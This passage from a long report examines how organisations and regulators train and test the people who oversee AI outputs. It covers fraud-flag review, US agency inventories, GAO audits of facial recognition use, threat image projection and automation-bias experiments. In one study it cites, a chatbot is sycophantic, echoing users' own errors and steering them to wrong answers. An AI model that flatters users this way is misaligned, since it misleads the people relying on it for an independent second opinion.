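- 14 correct flags, half of which look innocent at first;
- 8 unflagged claims, two of which contain fraud that the tool missed;
- 4 claims outside the tested range, which the officer should escalate.

When an officer clears a flagged claim, usually nobody investigates further, so some of the flags the agency counts as wrong may have been right. Using them as practice cases could teach new officers to repeat earlier officers' mistakes. The agency should fully investigate a random sample of cleared claims and take its practice cases from those.

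The officer then reviews 60 new flags, 30 wrong and 30 correct, without feedback. To pass, they must clear at least 24 of the wrong flags and no more than 3 of the correct ones, so anyone who refers every flag or clears every flag fails.

An officer who scored exactly the pass mark would make far fewer mistakes on real claims than the agency would by acting on every flag. If 40 of 100 flags were wrong, the officer would clear 32 of those, but also 6 of the 60 correct ones. That leaves 14 mistakes instead of 40.

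Sixty cases are enough to separate good officers from poor ones, though not from average ones. An officer who catches 90% of wrong flags and clears only 5% of correct ones will pass about 91% of the time, while one who catches 60% of wrong flags will pass less than 2% of the time. But an officer whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 61% chance of reaching 24 out of 30, so a narrow fail should lead to more practice and a second test with different cases. The agency might also set a higher pass mark for catching wrong flags, because a false accusation can leave a family without rent money.

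**What triggers retraining.** A calendar reminder is useful, but the agency should also act when the tool or its work changes:

- If the agency lowers the score at which the tool flags a claim, officers will see more flags and probably a larger share of wrong ones. They should get the new error rates and 20 fresh practice cases.
- If the supplier replaces the model or adds a source of data, the errors may move to types of claim that officers have learned to trust. Officers should retake the full test.
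- If the government introduces a new benefit, trainers should add it to the list of claims outside the tested range until the agency has enough results to remove it.
- If the share of wrong flags for any income type moves by more than ten percentage points, officers should retake the test even if the supplier insists that nothing has changed. The agency needs to check about 100 flags of each type to measure this, because with only 30 the share could move that much by chance.

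Most cosmetic updates don't need training, but one that puts the fraud score at the top of the file does, because officers would then see the score before forming their own view.

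## How do regulators check that overseers have been trained?

Most checks on training rely on what the employer reports. An agency's statement that it trains people proves very little. A course record proves that somebody attended, an audit can establish what the course covered, and monitoring shows how overseers behave at work. To find out how many errors overseers catch, someone has to test them on cases where the correct answer is already known, and regulators rarely require such tests outside airport security.

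### What US agencies declare

OMB's 2025 memo requires federal agencies to train the operators of high-impact AI. OMB checks this mainly through an annual inventory in which agencies list their AI uses. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a multiple-choice question on whether the agency has established "sufficient and periodic training" for operators. The agency doesn't have to describe the course or report how many people took it. OMB asks for a written answer about each system's potential impacts, so it could have asked for one about training.

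Agencies have to answer the inventory's question about training only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and the inventory doesn't cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the risk information that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires. A use was counted in that group if any one field was blank, so the figure doesn't show how many lacked training.

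AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the answers to the training question in OMB's consolidated file. Agencies reported that training was established for 45 of the 445 uses and in progress for 82. They gave no answer for the other 318. Many of those blanks don't indicate noncompliance, since the 445 uses include systems that agencies were still developing or piloting. Agencies reported established training for 35% of the 127 uses for which they gave an answer. It's unclear whether the file includes everything that agencies added to their own inventories in April 2026.

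Some answers look careless. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photos of their faces. The news site FedScoop reported that agents began using it in May 2025. In one version of the app's inventory entry, DHS answered the question on operator training with "Development of monitoring protocols is in-progess", the same misspelled sentence it gave for the question on monitoring. Whoever filled in the form apparently pasted the wrong line, so the entry doesn't show whether the agents had any training.

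### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices. If an agency still answered "in progress" for a deployed high-impact system after that date, its answer showed that it should have switched the system off.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither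 posted an update nor replied.

Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, which removed the duty to train their operators under the memo. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency that is short of time has an incentive to classify its tools this way.

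Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including nine for law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted another 110 uses that agencies should have presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether an AI system is part of the decision-making process. That test would also make it harder for agencies to avoid the question of whether overseers have been trained.

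DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department generally filled in the missing safeguards, but its border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explaining why and deleted the safeguards it had reported. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries too. DHS also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the previous inventory listed it as not yet deployed. OMB's form couldn't have shown whether that tool's users had training, because agencies answer the training question only for systems they report as deployed.

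### Matching course records to search logs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can check an agency's claims about training for itself. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial and nonprofit services to identify people in photos. An investigator uploads a photo of an unknown suspect or victim, the service returns possible matches from a huge collection of faces, and the investigator must then decide whether any of them is the right person.

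The agencies reported about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO found that they made about 60,000 of these while they did not require training in facial recognition. The true number of searches was higher because some agencies and services hadn't kept count.

| Agency | Training rule | What GAO found | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Recommended for some staff | 10 of 196 people who accessed Clearview AI had completed the training | Training required since December 2023 |
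| Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) | Required from March 2021 | 15 of 106 Clearview AI users searched before completing the training | Annual check of accounts since June 2024 |
| Marshals Service | Required from February 2023 | All three remaining users had completed the training | None reported |
| Customs and Border Protection | None | The agency didn't know how many searches its staff had made | Stopped using the services; created a required course for any future users |
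| ATF, DEA and Secret Service | None | About 7,700 searches between them | Had stopped using the services by April 2023 |

The HSI result is the most instructive because HSI thought its training rule was working. An official was supposed to see proof of training before opening an account, and managers told GAO they knew of nobody who had searched without training. The auditors compared the date each person finished the course with the dates of their searches. The 15 untrained users had made 569 of the 2,689 searches, or 21%. They averaged about 38 searches each, compared with 23 for trained users.

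Eleven of the 15 finished the training later, so an inspector who looked only at a list of completed courses at the end of March 2022 would have found four people missing, not 15. An auditor can therefore learn much more from completion records by comparing them with a log of who used the system and when. An agency could also prevent the problem by having the software refuse a login until the training system confirms that the person is up to date.

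The FBI recommended, but did not require, that people in one unit take training before using Clearview AI. Staff told the bureau's internal AI Ethics Council that the training was mandatory, and the council found the use ethical partly on that basis. The council could have discovered the error by asking for the training records of a few users.

The Marshals Service found an easy way to improve its training completion rate. It cut active accounts from 103 to three, trained those three people, and had everyone else send requests to them. This won't suit a benefits office where hundreds of officers review claims, but it makes sense for a tool that each person uses only a few times a year. Someone who runs searches every week also gets far more practice than an occasional user.

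Someone also has to monitor training records over time. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, aims for 90% of its screeners to complete their required training. Another GAO review found that five airports had fallen well below this target in 2018, with completion rates dropping by 15 to 26 percentage points in a year, and that TSA officials didn't know this until the auditors told them.

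### What an audit of the course can establish

People can count as trained after learning very different things. HSI's one-hour course on Clearview AI covered how to submit a photo and record a search, though staff also had to take a longer course on policy, the technology's limits and common problems with photos. The FBI's recommended course lasted 24 hours and taught people to compare ears, eyes and mouths, and to allow for ageing. The FBI course seems much closer to what an overseer needs when the software returns a plausible but wrong face. An auditor would only learn of these differences by reading the course materials, as GAO did.

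An auditor also needs a standard to compare the training materials with. The FBI's 2023 policy requires its training to follow guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of specialists in comparing faces, so an auditor can check the course against a text that the FBI didn't write. The Marshals Service instead relies on training from Clearview AI itself. The company knows its product well and goes through example searches with the marshals, but it has a commercial reason to say little about how often the product is wrong.

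Companies that want a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, hire a private certification body to audit them. The auditors first read the company's documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. They return for a surveillance audit each year, and the company needs a full recertification every three years. To check competence, an auditor would typically:

- choose a role, such as reviewing fraud flags, and ask what competence the company has decided that role needs;
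- pick several people who do the job and ask for evidence about each one, such as test results, course records or relevant experience;
- interview some of them or watch them work;
- ask how the company found out whether its training had worked.

An auditor who finds no evidence that anyone on a team is competent would probably record a major nonconformity, which the company has to correct before it can get the certificate. But the company itself sets the level of competence required. If it decided that reviewers only need to know how to log in, an auditor could question whether that was enough, but would find little in the standard to support the objection.

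Sampling can also miss people. If an auditor had picked ten of HSI's 106 users at random, the chance of missing all 15 untrained users would have been

$$\binom{91}{10}\bigg/\binom{106}{10} \approx 0.20.$$

GAO checked everyone's training records, which is feasible when the records are electronic. An ISO auditor with two days to cover an entire company usually has to check a sample instead.

An auditor can't tell from a syllabus what trainees remember. In 2013, TSA began phasing in a programme to evaluate whether its training gave screeners the right knowledge and improved their performance, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). GAO described the programme using the Kirkpatrick levels, a common model that separately assesses trainees' opinion of a course, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work and whether results improve. An auditor judging whether an AI course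 works should ask for evidence on the last two.

### Override rates and unopened files

The UK's ICO looked at behaviour as well as training courses when it examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Under UK law, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved. Most of the employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose which candidates to take forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

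In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager was trained to review all the scores from a tool that rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A record of course completion or an audit of the course content would not have revealed the problem.

An overall override rate could hide this too. Suppose the tool rates 300 candidates green and 700 red, and the manager turns down 60 of the greens and rejects every red without reading the file. The manager has overridden the tool in 6% of cases, which looks like independent judgment, but has never overridden a red rating. If the tool was wrong about 5% of the reds, 35 good applicants were rejected. Employers should therefore calculate the rate separately for each type of output, and log which files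 the manager opened. The log would show which files the manager couldn't have read, though it wouldn't prove that they read the ones they opened.

Regulators can't tell a good system from a passive reviewer by looking at the override rate, even a detailed one. In the hypothetical example below, both reviewers override 20 of 1,000 outputs, and every override is correct.

| | Accurate AI, alert reviewer | Poor AI, passive reviewer |
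|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Justified overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors among the 980 accepted outputs | 0 | 180 |

To tell these apart, someone has to recheck outputs that the reviewer accepted. A random sample of 100 would contain no errors in the first case and about 18 in the second. The second reviewer shouldn't see the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision, because either could sway them. Rechecking 100 files at ten minutes each takes about two working days, and I expect most employers would learn more from it than from a year of override statistics.

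Canada has considered making departments collect some of this information. Its November 2024 draft would have had them document clients' complaints and unexpected impacts alongside human overrides, and use the findings to correct problems. This is better than counting overrides alone, because a complaint may reveal an error that the officer let stand, but it would still miss most errors in the client's favour. The government said it had improved monitoring when it amended the directive in June 2025, but it may not have adopted this clause, so departments should check the current text.

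### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airport security has the best-developed system for testing overseers on the job. Real bombs in hand luggage are so rare that a screener could work for decades without seeing one, so ordinary results wouldn't show whether the screener would notice it. Threat image projection solves this by showing screeners images of threats that aren't in the bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported its introduction at US checkpoints as part of the Federal Aviation Administration's new baggage scanners.

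In a typical system, the test works like this:

1. The screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags as usual.
2. At random, the software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag.
3. The screener decides whether the bag looks suspicious, without knowing whether the software has added anything.
4. The software reveals the fictional item and tells the screener whether they caught or missed it. The screener can then check the original image, since the bag might also contain a real threat.
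5. The software records the result.

TSA used the results to evaluate individual officers and shape its training, according to its *Threat Image Projection*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries now require the method and that some airports use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. It also warns that the added images sometimes look unrealistic. Screeners might therefore learn to recognise the fakes and get high scores without becoming any better at finding real weapons.

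As well as the detection rate, supervisors need to know how often each screener stops harmless bags.

A test is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't receive all the results. GAO found that the test data TSA collected from airports was incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because some machines had incompatible software or couldn't upload results automatically. TSA also hadn't analysed the data nationally. It fixed most of the reporting problem after GAO's recommendation. In 2017 it then concluded that the test kept screeners vigilant but wasn't much use for designing courses, because the software inserts threats at random.

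This reason is only partly convincing. Random insertion doesn't stop TSA from counting which types of weapon screeners miss most, and with enough data those counts would help trainers. But the stored images may not resemble the latest threats, and TSA preferred to use intelligence, covert tests and special training sessions for that purpose.

Covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint, can also give misleading results. TSA decided in 2015 that earlier results from one of its programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates had probably been too high. It then hired a contractor to validate the results with independent tests. An employer that tests its own AI overseers has a reason to make them look good, so someone else should check the results.

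### What it would take to plant errors in AI review

An employer could test AI overseers in much the same way, by slipping wrong outputs into their normal work. This would be harder than at an airport, mainly because the AI's output is often about a real person.

Closed files with well-established right answers are probably the safest source of test cases. A benefits agency could take a claim from another region, change the names and attach a wrong fraud flag. If the officer reviewing it missed the error, nobody would lose money. The agency would have to keep the file out of its payment system and make sure it looked normal, since officers would soon learn to spot test files that had no phone number or previous letters.

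Planting a wrong output in a live case to test an overseer is risky. If a hospital hid a correct alert for a brain bleed to see whether the radiologist would find the bleed unaided, it could delay a real patient's treatment. Adding an old scan to the radiologist's list and automatically deleting the resulting report would be much safer. Similarly, an employer could test a clerk who oversees an AI agent that pays invoices by planting a payment request that lists the wrong bank details for a supplier, then blocking the payment whatever the clerk decided.

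Some jobs involve decisions that have no clear right answer. Everyone agrees that a bomb shouldn't get on a plane, but two good recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview. An employer can still test recruiters by planting factual errors in the AI tool's output, such as a score based on somebody else's CV or a degree that the tool failed to read. These tests would show whether recruiters check the facts, but not whether they have good judgment.

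If planted errors are rare, it takes a long time to measure an officer's catch rate. For an officer who reviews 50 cases a day, one in every 100 of them a planted error, collecting 30 results would take 60 working days. If the officer caught 24 of the 30 (80%), the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. With 100 planted errors the range would narrow to about 71–87%, but that would take 200 working days. Planting ten times as many errors would be faster, but officers would get used to seeing far more errors than the AI really makes and might start overriding correct outputs. One compromise is to plant few errors in daily work, combine the whole team's results to judge the training, and test individuals separately in a longer session.

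The employer should also include some verified correct outputs and count how many the officer overrides, so that a heavy-handed reviewer doesn't pass.

A regulator that relied on such tests would have to stop employers from choosing easy ones. It could keep its own collection of test cases, release a new batch each year and specify how employers report the results. TSA's missing data suggests that it is worth planning the reporting before anyone buys the software. All this would be expensive, so it makes most sense where an AI system handles many similar cases and a missed error does serious harm.

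### Who has paid a penalty?

Most of the penalties in the rules don't punish poor training directly. For US agencies, the main penalty is having to switch the AI off, which the Department of Labor said it had done where necessary. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory lacked information about many safeguards until July, and it isn't clear that the department switched off those systems in the meantime.

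In Canada, the published text of the directive that accompanied the November 2024 draft let the Treasury Board respond to breaches with any measure it considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. The text also referred to a framework with separate consequences for institutions and individuals. The draft left out the section containing these provisions, although the framework and the Act would still exist.

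The ICO has stronger powers over private companies. If an employer wrongly treats automated rejections as human decisions and fails to provide the legal safeguards, the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its recruitment findings, the ICO said employers could either provide those safeguards or make sure a person is meaningfully involved in every decision. An employer that did neither would risk that fine, and its lack of training would be part of the evidence.

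The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 is probably the nearest thing to a sanction for failing to train overseers. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to alert shop staff to suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or wrongly accuse customers, and that the company had failed to train staff adequately or warn them that matches could be wrong. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years.

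The alleged failures in that case also included poor testing and low-quality photos, so it doesn't establish what would happen to a company whose only fault was poor training. No regulator appears to have publicly penalised an organisation for that fault alone. Some of the relevant duties are too new to have led to penalties. California's privacy duties on automated decisions start in January 2027, and South Korea hasn't begun to impose fines.

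GAO has probably done more than any fine to get overseers trained, although it has no power to fine anyone. The FBI made training compulsory three months after GAO published its findings on facial recognition, and HSI and the border agency also changed their rules. GAO had access to the records, compared them with actual use and published the numbers. Other regulators with no power to punish could also do a lot of good if they had the same access.

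## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Some kinds of training help people catch AI errors, at least for an hour or two afterwards. Students who learned about automation bias followed less wrong advice, and students who had seen an automated system miss faults were more likely to notice the next one it missed. But each method reduced only one form of the bias. Short courses in comparing faces, which government agencies give to their own staff, had no measurable effect on accuracy. No published trial appears to have trained a random half of a group of people who oversee AI for a living, then counted both missed errors and wrongful overrides.

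### Doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half received sound recommendations for every case, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

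Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

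The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course worked, because every physician had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial is still useful because it measures how much harm wrong advice can do even after training.

The averages also include the three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If the planted errors caused the whole drop in that group's score, its first choice was right in about 62% of the flawed cases. So trained doctors often avoided the wrong answer, though not always by catching the chatbot's error. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. The trial measured missed errors, but its scores don't show how often doctors rejected correct recommendations.

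A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested two cues as an addition to training. It gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Physicians needed at least ten hours of training on language models to take part, according to the trial's registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average of three different language models' ratings.

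All the physicians had training, but those who also saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who didn't. The result makes sense because doctors can learn from a course that some advice will be wrong, but not which specific cases to doubt when they are working.

The physicians got both cues, so it's unclear which one helped. A trainer could pass on a benchmark score in one sentence, whereas the traffic light needs software that runs three more models on every case. The traffic light could also be green when all the models are wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the AI systems misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the team had started with the right answer. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, this rose to more than 10%. A hospital that adopts a traffic light should therefore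 let doctors practise on some cases where the light is green and the advice is wrong.

### General lessons about AI

Lessons in AI literacy can make people feel better informed. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took an interactive lesson in which they played a language model in training, and another 133 were in a control group. Those who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because the control material also covered AI's limitations.

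The study was about resisting persuasion and didn't test whether anyone caught an AI error. Self-rated AI literacy is weak evidence that someone can catch these errors, since people can learn how a language model works without learning to notice when it has misread a payslip.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Participants ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. A lesson in AI literacy had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final ranking. Only the quality of a person's first ranking significantly predicted the accuracy of the final one.

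The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's own mistakes, and final rankings followed a similar pattern. A general lesson can't easily fix this, because advice that repeats a person's own opinion looks like independent support. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams passed up 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct AI advice, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer.

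Judging a case before looking at the AI's output is still a good habit, but these results suggest that an overseer who works with a chatbot should write the provisional decision somewhere the chatbot can't see it. A benefits officer who types "I think this claim is fraudulent, do you agree?" loses much of the value of a second opinion.

Literacy training may still help people benefit more from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had such training. Training could have this effect without making doctors better at catching errors, for example by teaching them to write better prompts.

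### Telling people about automation bias

In the classic experiment on instruction, from the 1990s, Skitka had 144 students fly simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. An automated monitor announced events and told the students what to do. Six times it told them to do the wrong thing, and it failed to announce six other events. The students' gauges and map were always right, and the students knew the monitor could make mistakes.

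The students got one of three sets of instructions:

- **Normal training:** they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map.
- **Verification training:** they must check every instruction.
- **Automation bias training:** they must check every instruction, and people tend to rely too much on such aids. The trainer explained commission and omission errors and how to avoid them.

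On average, students with normal training followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those with verification training followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Students who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59, about a third fewer than those with normal training (a difference of 0.75 standard deviations). That is a respectable effect for a few minutes of explanation, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

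Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the monitor failed to announce, and none of the training had a detectable effect on this. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the experiment, also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives the student an occasion to check. When the monitor misses an event, nothing appears on the screen, so the student has to keep checking without a prompt.

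Two simpler remedies failed. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did having a second crew member. An employer who adds "please check this output carefully" to every screen probably does very little to help people catch errors.

General warnings that machines are unreliable also seem unlikely to help. In the earlier experiment in Skitka's report, students thought the monitor's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Although they underestimated its accuracy, they still followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions on average. Students who thought the monitor made more mistakes tended to follow fewer wrong instructions, but the experiment can't show whether their doubts were the cause.

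*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Telling overseers a system's specific error rate may be more useful than giving them a warning. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for mines with an automated detector, and only some of them knew how often it raised false alarms. Those who didn't know were more willing to report a mine when the detector raised more false alarms, even though mines were no more common. Those who knew stayed about as cautious as before. This supports teaching overseers the error rate of their own system, but staying cautious doesn't mean that people got better at telling a real mine from a false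 alarm.

### Letting people meet the failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey separated the effect of hearing about failures from the effect of experiencing them. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the tanks, gas flows and recent readings themselves.

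All the students first learned to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, after trainers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students. It missed two of the ten for the other half, and the experimenter gave those students feedback on which faults they had noticed.

The test, later in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

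| | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The results for the first missed fault are strong evidence that practice with failures helps. Each group had only about a dozen people, so one person could shift a group's percentage by eight to ten points, but that is far too little to explain a 62-point gap.

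By the second missed fault, the gap had almost disappeared. The students who had only heard a warning had now experienced a real failure and apparently learned from it. This suggests that people can learn the lesson on the job, but someone may be harmed in the process. For example, a radiologist might discover that the software misses small brain bleeds only after overlooking one in a patient.

Practice with missed faults did not help trainees catch the wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by the same group that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. People who learn that one function of a machine is unreliable seem to trust its other functions as much as before.

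Trainers should include every type of failure they want people to catch. A fraud officer who practises only on claims the tool wrongly flagged may become good at clearing innocent claimants but remain poor at noticing fraud the tool missed.

The experiment also suggests why people accept a wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, while those who later accepted it had checked 49%. But about a fifth of the students who accepted it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Telling them to check more would not have helped, because they needed practice at interpreting what they saw.

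This evidence seems at first to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are right if "prevent" means eliminate, since Skitka's best-trained students still followed two out of every five wrong instructions. But reducing missed errors by a third would be well worth a short lesson in most offices.

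*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed 577 people an AI that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, with its errors on either easy or hard tasks. People who saw more errors were willing to pay less for the AI's help, but whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks had no consistent effect. The participants may have learned that the AI was unreliable without learning where, which would make them more suspicious overseers but no better at spotting its errors. Feedback after each case should help, but only if it explains what kind of case it was.

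### When fewer missed errors is no improvement

Neither Skitka nor Bahner and colleagues counted how often students rejected correct advice. Their students might have caught more errors partly by ignoring more good advice, and a course that made people reject all advice would have appeared to work.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made decisions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%. They therefore rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, which made them only 1.4 times as likely to reject advice when it was wrong. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, their overrides would have improved accuracy only if that ratio had been above three. Their decisions were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done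 better to accept all of the AI's advice.

The experiment compared different ways of presenting the AI's advice, not different kinds of training. The presentations changed how often people agreed with the AI, but hardly changed how well they could tell good advice from bad. Similarly, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept both its correct and its incorrect recommendations.

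### Professional courses in comparing faces

Police forces and passport offices have for years trained people to compare faces, so face comparison is the best place to see whether professional courses work. The job closely resembles AI oversight when facial recognition software has proposed the match.

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses and tested four of them. The trainees took face-matching tests before and after their course, and a comparison group took other training.

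| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, an hour each | 60 students | 30 students who took a course on workplace health and safety | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half a day, in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 people recruited online who took a course on conflict resolution | No improvement on any of three tests |
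| Three days, in person | 32 staff of a UK police service | 20 students who took training already known not to work | Improvement on two tests, but none on images like those in real cases |

The main tests had equal or nearly equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so trainees couldn't raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious. Accuracy accounted for both non-matching pairs wrongly accepted and matching pairs wrongly rejected.

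The findings on the half-day course are the most worrying because the trainees were real staff, with an average of seven years in the job. Depending on the test, the results were 5 to 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it worked. Yet 93% of the trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the comparison group, who took a course on conflict resolution.

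An employer who judged this course by feedback forms would have called it a great success. But the course could do harm if it makes officers more confident in their decisions without improving them.

The three-day course did somewhat better. It taught people to compare faces feature by feature, and trainees improved on a standard test with clear photos. On images that resembled their casework, such as a mugshot next to a poor CCTV still, they got 72% right after training, compared with 71% for the students in the comparison group. These images may have been too poor for anyone to compare fine details, but police officers often have images like them.

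These findings cast doubt on the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group's guidelines, which the FBI's training has to follow. Towler and colleagues point out that the guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended training works, and that the short courses complied with them. Complying with the guidelines therefore doesn't show that a course improves accuracy. The FBI's 24-hour course may be more effective because it is much longer than the ones that failed, but its length alone doesn't prove that.

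Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Towler and colleagues cite a study in which passport officers looked for a person among faces selected by recognition software, a task they did every day at work. The officers got more than half of their decisions wrong and did no better than untrained novices. Several studies of people who make fast, high-volume comparisons found no improvement with years of service.

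Facial examiners, who compare faces slowly and in detail for criminal investigations, tend to outperform novices. They get more rigorous training, as well as feedback and mentoring from senior colleagues. Any of these could explain their skill, but so could natural talent or motivation. Some experimental evidence supports mentoring, because people who were poor at comparing faces became more accurate after working with someone who was good at it.

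### Choosing people who are already good

Towler and colleagues suggest that agencies consider recruiting people with a natural aptitude for faces, or combining several people's judgments with each other or with those of algorithms. All three approaches have substantially improved accuracy. For a police force with a limited budget, giving every applicant a 20-minute matching test would probably achieve more than sending everyone on a half-day course.

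It's less clear whom to choose to oversee an AI. The obvious choice is the person who is best at the underlying work, and expertise certainly helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
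|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

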